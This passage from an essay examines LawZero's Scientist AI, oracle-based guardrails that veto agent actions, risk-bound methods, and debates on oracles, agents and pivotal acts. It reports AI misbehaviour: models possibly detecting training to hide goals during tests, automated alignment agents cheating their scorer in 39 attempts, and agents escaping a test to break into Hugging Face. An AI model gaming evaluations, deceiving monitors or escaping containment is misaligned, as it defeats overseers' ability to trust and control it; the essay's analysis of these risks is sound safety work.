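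Bengio described two practical steps to Wiblin. LawZero would train small models from scratch with its method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also further train existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. This second step is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantee, because those models have already learned by imitating people. It could still show whether a model can become more honest without becoming less capable.

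By late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor, and none had turned up elsewhere by December. The one experiment on the page used ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn to distinguish a disturbance that developers use in training from one that they sometimes add when the model is in use. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such clues to recognise that it is in training. If so, a model with a hidden goal could behave well during a test, which would make the proposed search for dangerous predictors less reliable.

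### Will it arrive too late?

Wiblin reports the criticism that Scientist AI may come too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match. When he spoke to Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government help. Training a full-scale model would cost billions.

In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will help pay for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. The funding should be enough for serious experiments, but it is well short of what Bengio says a leading model would cost.

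The schedule is also tight. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 people in July and planned to reach 100 within a year. Their immediate goal was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. Be Giant expects LawZero to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to its favourable November essay *How to keep AI in check?*. METR's figures show that the length of tasks agents can do grew from a few minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years, so the agents these products would have to check may be much more capable than today's.

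Bengio replies that the design needs less new technology than it seems to. LawZero can use the same kinds of neural networks as other companies, the same methods for adjusting them and much of the same data. It mainly has to change the format of the data and what training rewards. He also argues that even a 1% chance of human extinction justifies trying several approaches, and says he sees no better one. That argument is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't make the project more likely to succeed. The shared technology does, though the leading companies can also use it to keep improving their agents while LawZero tests its first small models.

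One reader of the interview thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a worldwide ban on superintelligence came first, so that developers could build Scientist AI carefully. Bengio wants something similar. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reported in November that he is calling on companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. If they did, LawZero could spend several years finding out whether its two numbers are small. Without a pause, it will probably have to offer its guardrail before anyone knows whether they are.

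## An oracle as a check on another system's actions

The guardrail that LawZero hopes other companies will attach to their agents can veto an agent's actions. When the agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or opening a valve, ordinary code first uses the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause a harm that people have specified. If the estimate is over a limit, the code blocks the action, and the agent must propose something else or stop. LawZero wants the predictor to take account of the agent's past behaviour as well as the action itself.

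In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argued for using an oracle as the check because judging a plan requires knowing its consequences but not having goals. He compared the agent to a prisoner, who may lie, and the check to a guard, who must not. Bengio thought very powerful agents would eventually overwhelm the weaker models that companies use as monitors. A company could use its strongest agent as the monitor instead, but that agent might also lie.

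A predictor trained to have no goals would avoid this problem, if LawZero can build one. It would still have to estimate risk without knowing which explanation of the world is true.

### The worst explanation that remains plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from an imaginary committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts the highest risk that any member assigns to an action, it can't underestimate the true risk. If it votes on whether the action is dangerous, the others could outvote the member who is right. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method needs a way to ignore those with very little evidence.

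Suppose an AI agent runs a town's waterworks and proposes using less disinfectant to save money. The possible harm is an outbreak of illness, and three explanations fit the past water tests.

| Explanation | Posterior probability | Chance of an outbreak if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river is clean all year | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Heavy rain washes in some bacteria | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
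| Sewage leaks in and the sensor misses it | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.0307, so the average chance of an outbreak is about 3.1%, which is the best single estimate for somebody who trusts the posterior probabilities. But if sewage is leaking in, the chance is 50%, about sixteen times the average. The worst plausible case is 50% if the sewage explanation counts as plausible and 2% if it doesn't.

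For independent data, Bengio and colleagues need no separate test of plausibility. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by its chance of harm, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's chance of harm as the bound. Here they would pick the sewage explanation, and the bound would be 50%. They prove that the true chance of harm is no higher than the bound under four conditions:

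- The observations are independent draws from one unchanging source.
- The true theory is on a finite or countable list of theories, with a starting probability above zero.
- No two theories on the list predict the same pattern of observations.
- There is enough data. The theorem guarantees that some amount is enough but doesn't specify how much.

The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with a higher posterior probability than any other. If the rule picks a different theory, that theory has a lower posterior probability but at least as large a product of posterior probability and chance of harm, so the chance of harm under it must be at least as high as under the true theory.

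The last condition is a serious weakness in practice. If further tests reduce the sewage explanation's posterior probability to 0.005, its product falls to 0.0025, the rain explanation then has the largest product, and the bound drops to 2%. If sewage is leaking in after all and the test results were misleading by chance, the bound is far too low, and the waterworks cannot tell that it needed more data.

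The method can also fail if the list of theories doesn't include the true one. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the only two theories give it equal and opposite biases. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If only one of those theories predicted harm from an action, the check would keep switching between refusing the action and allowing it.

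### When an agent's actions shape its data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it does today affects what it sees tomorrow. The probability assigned to the true theory can therefore drop early and never recover. Suppose two theories start at 50% each, and the first observation has a 10% chance under the true theory but is certain under its rival. If that observation occurs, the true theory falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If both theories make identical predictions about everything afterwards, it stays there. With independent draws from the same distribution, the test would repeat, and the rival's prediction would soon fail.

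Bad luck can lower the true theory's posterior, but for any failure rate δ, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the posterior never falls below δ times its starting probability. If the truth starts at 20% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls below 1%. This is because 1 divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. In this example it starts at 5, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 100, which corresponds to a posterior of 1%.

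Bengio and colleagues use this to decide which theories count as plausible when the data are dependent.

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a certain fraction, the cutoff, of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest chance of harm among the theories that remain.

If the cutoff is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result is at least the true chance of harm, at every step and for every action. The list of theories must still be countable and include the true one, but the theories no longer have to be distinct.

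At the waterworks, a cutoff of 0.1 keeps the rain explanation, because 0.25 is more than 0.1 × 0.95, and drops the sewage explanation, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. The bound is then 2%. A cutoff of 0.04 keeps all three explanations, which makes the bound 50%. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps only the clean-river explanation, which makes it 0.1%.

Which of these cutoffs the waterworks can use depends on how sure it needs to be that the bound holds. If the three explanations started out equally likely, a cutoff of 0.1 guarantees only about a 70% probability that it does. For 95%, the cutoff must be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. The sewage explanation then counts, so the waterworks has to treat the proposal as having a 50% chance of causing an outbreak.

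A badly chosen cutoff can also make the "worst plausible case" less cautious than the average. With a limit of 3%, the waterworks would reject the proposal if it used the average of 3.1%, but accept it if it used the bound of 2%.

### Slot machines that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, each described by ten binary digits that the agent can see. A machine's average payout is the number of positions where both its digits and a hidden string of ten binary digits have a 1, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden strings is a theory. The agent updates its beliefs after every payout and favours the machines it expects to pay most.

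If a payout exceeds a certain size, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers set that size close to what the best machine pays on average in a typical game, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. A game lasts at most 25 plays, and it ends early if the check blocks all ten machines.

They ran 10,000 games with each check, at several limits on the chance of an explosion.

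| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Uses the true hidden string, which a real check could not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, but many at a limit of 10% |
| Uses the average over all theories | No explosions at low limits; frequent ones at higher limits, generally with lower payouts than the check that knew the truth |
| Worst plausible theory, cutoff near 1 | Rarely refused a machine, so explosions were frequent |
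| Worst plausible theory, middling cutoff | Similar to the average, sometimes with lower payouts and more explosions, and sometimes the opposite |
| Worst plausible theory, cutoff near 0 | Refused almost everything, with few explosions and low payouts |
| Largest product, the rule for independent data | About as cautious as a cutoff near 0, although its assumptions did not hold |

Apart from the guarantee, the results give little reason to prefer the worst plausible theory to the average. Each theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires a cutoff below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. At cutoffs that low, the check refused almost everything.

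In a separate test, where the agent played at random and nothing was refused or exploded, larger cutoffs gave a bound at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of these successes involved the safer machines. For machines with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large cutoff usually gave too low an estimate, so the check was least reliable where an error would do the most harm.

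The game was also easier than any real use. The list of theories was short and always included the true one, and everyone agreed on what counted as an explosion. There are far too many theories of the real world to check one by one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior, but they warn that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posterior. They also leave open how to correct for the networks' errors.

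### Comparing action with refusal

The rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has no search for the worst plausible theory. It uses the predictor's own estimate, which approximates the average over theories, and it asks how much an answer would add to the risk. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The code withholds an answer if

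log(odds of harm if released) − log(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a limit chosen by the designers. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the code withholds an answer and 1% if it releases it. The odds are 0.001 / 0.999 and 0.01 / 0.99, so releasing the answer multiplies them by about 10.1. The natural logarithm of 10.1 is about 2.3. The code withholds the answer if α is 2 and releases it if α is 3. An α of 0.69 would allow the odds to double at most.

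Comparing an action with refusal corrects a fault in the earlier checks, which looked only at the total chance of harm. A patient might have a 30% chance of dying untreated and a 10% chance with a drug. A check that refuses anything with more than a 5% chance of death would refuse the drug, but the newer rule would allow it because the drug lowers the risk.

Log-odds measure proportional increases, which suits rare disasters better than common harms. An answer that raises the chance of harm by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%, adds only 0.41 to the log-odds, so it passes at an α of 0.69. An answer that raises the chance from one in a billion to one in a hundred million adds 2.3 and fails. To prevent infinite log-odds, the designers also treat all probabilities below a set floor as equal, but a floor of one in a million would let answers like the second one pass.

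The average still takes unlikely explanations into account. If the waterworks has a 0.1% chance of an outbreak without the change, the average of 3.1% is a rise of about 3.5. Without the sewage explanation, the average would be 0.6% and the rise only 1.8. With an α of 2, the sewage explanation is therefore enough to stop the change, although its probability is only 5%. With an α of 4, the change goes ahead, even though the chance of an outbreak is 50% if sewage is leaking in.

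Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent takes 100 actions that each add 0.05. The check allows all of them, but if the increases add up, they total 5, and a 0.1% chance of harm becomes about 13%. The slot machines had the same problem. If each play has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 plays is about 93%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore sets a second limit for the whole sequence of answers and suggests dividing it among them. The shares can become impractically small. If the odds may at most double over 1,000 actions, an equal share lets each action raise them by about 0.07%, so the predictor would have to notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.10007%. Deducting only the risk each action adds would waste less of the total, but it would still require measuring very small differences accurately.

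### What refusals cost

A strict check refuses many harmless actions. If the waterworks' probabilities are right, about 97 of every 100 proposals like this one that it refuses would have done no harm. Refusing is worthwhile only if the possible harm is more than about 32 times as great as the savings. An outbreak is easily that bad, but an invoice sent to the wrong address would not be.

Wrongful refusals become a bigger problem as tasks get longer. If a check wrongly refuses 1% of harmless steps, an agent has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task without an interruption. Companies could have a person review each refusal, but they built agents largely to avoid waiting for people. They will be tempted to raise α until the interruptions stop, which would also let more harmful actions through.

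More data will not remove every unnecessary refusal. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One such theory might be that the waterworks' pumps are safe until next January and will then poison the town. If describing that exception takes ten extra binary digits, the theory starts out 1,024 times less likely than its simpler rival, and no test before January can separate them. A cutoff of 0.01 excludes the theory, but a cutoff of 0.0001 keeps it, so the check blocks running the pumps in January. A stronger guarantee needs a lower cutoff, which admits more theories like this. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help, but they have not shown that this would be enough.

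Refusing an agent's proposed action can itself be dangerous. A waterworks can't stop disinfecting its water while it waits for a better proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore says a check on an agent needs a cautious default action. At the waterworks, this could be keeping the existing dose. In an emergency nobody planned for, there may be no safe default.

### Who defines the harm and who installs the check

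Someone has to decide what counts as harm before the check can estimate its probability. Under the 2026 rule, the designers name the harmful event in advance. The 2024 method could instead learn about harm from data, but it would need a reliable source of records showing when harm occurred, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work.

Relying on records to learn about harm raises a further problem. Suppose the waterworks learns of outbreaks from clinics. One theory is that harm happens when people fall ill, and another is that harm happens when a clinic reports illness. As long as the clinics report every case, no observation favours either theory. An agent then proposes disconnecting the reporting system, which is harmless on the second theory. If the cutoff is low enough to keep both theories, and disconnecting the system is harmful on the first, the check will block the proposal.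 It has to do so the first time, because once the reports are wrong, new records will favour the wrong theory.

Once the harm is defined, the check protects mainly against hidden goals in the agent it monitors. The agent's reason for reducing the disinfectant doesn't matter, because the water is equally dangerous whether the agent is malicious or mistaken. LawZero's safety theorem covers only the predictor, so it does not guarantee this protection.

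The check can catch an unforeseen cause of a harm that its designers named, such as a new kind of contamination that makes people ill, but it can't catch a harm they didn't name. For example, companies tested whether CFCs were poisonous or flammable, and those tests didn't detect the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer.

An oracle check can also stop a customer from misusing a company's agent, because the code refuses a harmful action no matter who asks for it. The company itself can still remove the code, or reverse it so that the agent carries out the actions most likely to harm a rival. The essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* notes that no theorem about how developers train a predictor can establish that nobody will add a scaffold to it.

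The check offers no protection from an agent whose operator never installs it. A waterworks that uses the check is safer from its own agent, but another company's unchecked agent could still break into the waterworks' controls. Making reluctant developers install the check would take laws or agreements.

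## What an oracle's owner can do about other people's unsafe AI

A company that builds a perfectly safe oracle removes only the risk from its own AI. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a dangerous agent. The chance that at least one of them does is about 65%. If one developer builds a perfectly safe oracle instead, that chance falls only to about 61%.

| What the developers do | Chance that at least one builds a dangerous agent |
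|---|---|
| All ten build agents | 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% |
| One builds only an oracle, and nobody else uses its answers | 1 − 0.9^9 = 61% |
| The oracle's answers halve the risk from four of the other nine | 1 − 0.95^4 × 0.9^5 = 52% |
| The oracle's answers halve the risk from all nine | 1 − 0.95^9 = 37% |

The oracle's own safety lowers the total by about four percentage points. Its answers could lower it by another 24 points, but only if they change what all nine other developers do.

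Real developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose one of the nine has a 50% chance of building a dangerous agent and the other eight have a 5% chance each. The chance that at least one of them builds one is then 67%. Halving the risk from the eight careful developers lowers this to 59%. Halving the risk from the reckless one lowers it to 50%, but that developer is probably the least interested in advice. There will also be new developers. If ten more reach the same stage, each with the reduced risk of 5%, the 37% in the table rises to 62%.

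A LessWrong commenter claimed that everybody who had done useful work on oracles understood that leaving several organisations with oracles for long would end in disaster, and that the question was whether somebody who had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world. Another commenter replied that the published papers, including *Thinking Inside the Box*, discussed only how to contain an oracle.

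### Alignment methods that others can copy

An oracle could tell its owner how to train other AI systems to do what their developers intend, which is the aim of alignment research. Other developers would then have to test the method, pay for it and accept any loss of performance.

The best evidence that AI can find such methods comes from agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each kind. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

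The score combined three to five published tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed, so improving from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls sharply when a method does poorly on any one test. Closing 64% of the gap on one test and 1% on another gives 8%, whereas the ordinary average would be 32.5%.

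The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

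The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not test and revise their methods. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the 85% comes from the best of many attempts in each run, while the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Other developers are more likely to copy a method if it works on full-sized systems and costs little. In an early test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, had closed 72%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a similar but less encouraging experiment from April. Agents did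 far better than two human researchers at using a weak model to train a stronger one, but their best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the August improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which companies use heavily to make agents.

These systems could run experiments, which an oracle can't do. The human researchers had one try each, so they were closer to an oracle that somebody consults once. An oracle's owner could run each suggested experiment and report the result, but the agents tried about 150 methods for each problem, and relaying that many would take a person weeks. Ordinary code could run the experiments instead, but that would give the system a little executive power.

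The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a lucky score, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. An oracle without goals would have no reason to do either.

All this depended on published tests, which don't exist for the hardest problems in alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train agents to win human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. LawZero's predictor would avoid that pressure because its developers would not train it on approval. It could still make mistakes unlike any a human would make, or rely on arguments that nobody can follow. Its owner might then have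 a correct method for making superintelligent agents safe but be unable to show anybody else that it was correct.

### Evidence for governments

Developers who ignore good advice may still obey laws, so an owner could use the oracle to convince governments that an AI system is dangerous. This would still depend on legislators and regulators acting.

Governments may not act even on good evidence. In a 2022 discussion of this idea, one reader pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments had seen frightening results and had proposals for regulating the work, but had not banned it. The reader thought AI would be harder to regulate, because its dangers are harder to see and there is much more money in it.

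An oracle's answer is also poor evidence to anyone who doesn't already trust its owner. If a company announces that its oracle gives a competitor's new agent a 40% chance of escaping control, the competitor will reply that the company wants to sell its own product. Outsiders can't tell whether the company reported the answer honestly or asked the question 20 ways and published the worst result. But if the oracle can describe a test in which the agent visibly disobeys its operators, a regulator can run the test without trusting the oracle.

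An oracle's owner could have it write persuasive messages, but the same method would work about as well for a developer who wrongly believed that its agent was safe. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims from an AI persuaded people about as well as true ones.

### Ways of checking that others keep an agreement

Governments that agree to restrict dangerous AI will want to know whether the others are cheating. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres, one of which is secretly training a forbidden system, and inspectors can visit 50 a year. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of finding it. Suppose an oracle then studies electricity records and picks out 100 suspicious sites, with a 90% chance that the secret one is among them. If the inspectors visit 50 of those at random, their chance rises to 45%.

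To get this benefit, the country has to hand over its electricity records and let the inspectors in. It may refuse if the oracle belongs to a rival, because the rival could invent a suspicion to look inside a military site. The oracle would be more useful for designing equipment that both sides can examine, such as a meter that records how much computation a data centre does and shows if anyone has tampered with it. Each government could have its own engineers check the design. Chipmakers or data-centre operators would then have to install the meters, and inspectors would have to read them.

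### Defences against an agent that somebody releases

An oracle could also help people prepare for a dangerous agent. For example, it could find software flaws before an agent exploits them. AI systems have already found flaws in the Linux kernel. Each program's maintainers would have to fix the flaws, and all its users would have to install the fixes.

Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws, the oracle finds 90, and the staff repair 80% of those. Twenty-eight flaws remain, 18 of which the staff know about, and an intruder may need only one. If the list of flaws leaks, it will help the intruder more than it helped the hospital. Better defences reduce the damage a dangerous agent does, which could determine whether people survive it, but they don't make anybody less likely to build one, so the 61% stays the same.

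### Forecasts of what others are about to do

Forecasts could help with all of these decisions. A regulator might ask how likely a new model is to cause an accident if its developer releases it now, and how much a six-month delay would reduce that risk. Forecasts are also becoming cheaper and faster. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast by human superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The startup FutureSearch offers an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

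AI forecasters improved greatly in 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of the best AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about events in the first months of the year. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the gap was 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The cup covers only about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

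In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

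The AI systems may also be copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and that price is already a forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had beaten the price it was given, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The median superforecaster was one of the two that came closest. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but no market offers a reliable price on whether an unreleased AI will escape control.

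Regulators would mostly need other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog essay from 2026, lists some that AI systems have not yet shown they can make:

- A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if some other event occurs. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did much worse than on ordinary questions.
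- A causal forecast estimates what difference an action makes. Accidents might be more common in countries with strict AI laws because accidents led to the laws. Researchers at the institute are studying such forecasts in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.
- A long-range forecast covers years or decades, so researchers have to wait that long to check it.
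- Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

The systems in these contests are partly agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes them as language models in a scaffold that guides their research. Within two minutes of receiving a question about the common cold, one had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. But it only needed to be able to look things up, and its final output was a probability with reasons. An oracle that could search stored documents would be at little disadvantage, so forecasting is probably the use in which it could compete best.

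Better forecasts might not reach the people who could prevent a disaster. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the fastest buyers so far, although one startup has worked for the British government. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts well may now be harder than producing them. Publishing a forecast can also make matters worse. If an oracle's owner publishes a forecast that one laboratory will probably build superintelligence within a year, its rivals may cut safety tests to catch up.

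### Could people with an oracle police everyone else?

In a 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's tool proposal, one reader asked whether humans with a superintelligent oracle could police how others developed and used active superintelligent systems. Most replies discussed whether a self-driving car counts as a tool. Elsewhere in the debate, another reader came closer to an answer by noting that the Singularity Institute wanted to build a Friendly agent partly to stop others from building bad ones. Karnofsky thought the danger of such an agent outweighed its benefit. To refute him, his critics had to show either that the agent was less dangerous than he believed or that a tool would be less effective. The reader found the second claim easier to defend.

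Using an oracle to help police dangerous AI projects seems easier to defend. Police have to find a dangerous project, judge how dangerous it is and stop it. An oracle with enough data could help with finding and judging, but people with legal authority, or with weapons, would have to do the stopping. If the projects move faster than the police, the police will want to automate that step too. A systems administrator in the 2012 discussion said he routinely wrote a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Someone replied that programs don't make this change by themselves, which is true, but police under pressure would have a strong reason to make it.

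### Yudkowsky's case against weak AI

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that only a very powerful system could solve the problem of other developers' unsafe AI. Because computer chips are widespread and algorithms are published, he expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one could. He thought an agreement among the largest developers to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

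A weak AI doesn't help, because other developers can still build unsafe systems. Yudkowsky compared it to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but doesn't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. Somebody would therefore have to use AI for a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anybody else from building an unsafe system. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but he thought it gave a rough idea of how much power a pivotal act would take.

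He then denied that any pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. People can't stop every other developer today, because those developers resist and are about as capable. An AI that could stop them would have to devise things that people are nowhere near devising, and he thought a system that capable could also kill everybody. It would have to be safe because of its design, since it would not be too weak to do harm.

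This is a strong argument against relying on route planners or today's forecasting systems. It is less decisive against a superhuman oracle, which its builders would make safe by leaving out goals rather than by limiting its capability. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that any system clever enough to manipulate people is dangerous if it can exchange information with them. That argument fails if LawZero can build a capable predictor that doesn't want anything. But the owner would still have to carry out the pivotal act, with people and machines following a plan too complicated for them to check. Armstrong raises the same objection to planning tools, but here the plan would affect the whole world.

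Yudkowsky also assumes that other people's resistance will not change. Some measures that would slow dangerous AI, such as inspecting data centres, need no superhuman skill. Governments have not adopted them because they are unwilling, and evidence can change that. Yudkowsky scorned a milder proposal of this kind, using GPT-4 to spread scientific arguments on Twitter, because it would not stop a determined company. He is probably right about Twitter, but governments can stop a company once they decide to.

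### Critch's case against pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that no single weak system could stop others from building unsafe AI, but thought that planning a pivotal act was itself harmful. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) argues that a laboratory that intends to destroy other people's chips will frighten its competitors into hurrying to act first. Such a laboratory also has to hire people willing to break into other companies' property, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether they would one day turn on their employer.

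In the ten-developer example, suppose one developer's plan frightens the other nine into cutting corners, raising each one's risk of causing a disaster from 10% to 15%. The total risk from the nine then rises from 61% to 77%. A pivotal act that succeeds in time removes this risk, so the planner needs a success rate of about 20% to bring the total back to 61%. The planner needs about 52% to match an oracle whose answers halve each developer's original 10% risk. Neither figure includes the chance that the planner's own AI causes the disaster.

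One of Critch's readers replied that his argument leaves out the comparison that matters, between acting alone and persuading the world's governments to act together. The reader thought acting alone could have bad effects and still be several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Another reader doubted that acting alone would work even if the chips were destroyed, because governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild the factories, so its AI would have to be able to defeat every army in the world.

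Critch proposed a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. He imagined an "AI immune system", with much more secure computers and a network of devices that could disable equipment running a rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. One company might design the devices, and different governments might decide whether to install them. He argued that trying to cooperate would be safer and more practical than one laboratory acting alone, though he didn't claim that the institutions would succeed.

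Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening than destroying chips only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anybody could be sure that whoever controlled the devices would stay friendly. Other readers pointed out that a program that detects rogue AI has to process data from many sources and accept frequent updates, which gives a clever AI ways to break into it. One reader who knew hardware well explained that engineers can make some computers extremely hard to attack by fixing their code permanently and running several copies that check one another, but these computers do simple, unchanging jobs. False alarms are also a problem. If the network watched a billion computers and wrongly disabled one in a million each year, it would destroy 1,000 harmless machines a year,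 some of them in countries that might regard this as an attack.

These objections count heavily against the immune system, but much less against spreading the work among institutions, which suits an oracle better than a pivotal act does. The oracle's answers can go to a software company, a regulator and a foreign government, and each can check them and refuse to act. This makes the process slow, and one large developer can defeat it by refusing.

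### What an agent would add

An agent could do some of this work without waiting for anybody, such as running safety experiments all night, repairing software as soon as it found a flaw, or shutting down a rival's computers without a court order. Suppose such an agent cut the risk from each of the other nine developers to 2.5%, compared with 5% for the oracle, but had a 10% chance of being dangerous itself. The total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.975^9, or 28%, which is better than the oracle's 37%. If the agent cut the others' risk only to 4%, the total would be 38%, slightly worse than with the oracle. The oracle would also be safer if the agent cut the others' risk to 2.5% but had more than about a 21% chance of being dangerous.

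How much an agent would add depends on the job. In alignment research, running experiments was probably a large part of the Claude agents' success, and they needed to do that only inside a closed computer system. A closed system reduces the risk but does not remove it, as OpenAI's agents showed when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. An agent would add little to forecasting beyond the ability to look things up. It would not speed up inspections or new laws much either, because most of the delay comes from getting people to agree.

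An agent would make the most difference in stopping a developer who refuses to stop. This would also be its most dangerous use, because an agent that can shut down any laboratory in the world gives its owner power over everybody else, even if it has no hidden goals and follows instructions perfectly. An owner could get some of the agent's benefits by letting it run experiments and repair the software of people who ask for help, while leaving action against other developers to governments. Those governments would need the will to act, which neither an oracle nor an agent can give them without manipulating them.

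## Rules that permit tools and forbid autonomous general AI

One proposal is for governments to allow tools and oracles but forbid anyone from building a general-purpose agent. A developer who builds only tools does little about other people's unsafe AI, but a rule that binds everyone would address that danger directly, if it could withstand the commercial pressure to build agents.

### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

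Gwern's economic argument suggests that a rule permitting tools and forbidding autonomous general AI would fail, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage. Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* that aiming for oracles makes agreement easier. He said his confidence was low, and he assumed that engineers could already build a capable oracle that answers honestly without manipulating anyone.

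Byrnes wrote that if an oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a better one, make the changes themselves and repeat the process. This would narrow the gap with agents, although each round would have to wait for people. People could also ask the oracle how to design a safe agent, but they would then have an agent, and Byrnes thought a safe agent would be easy to make dangerous.

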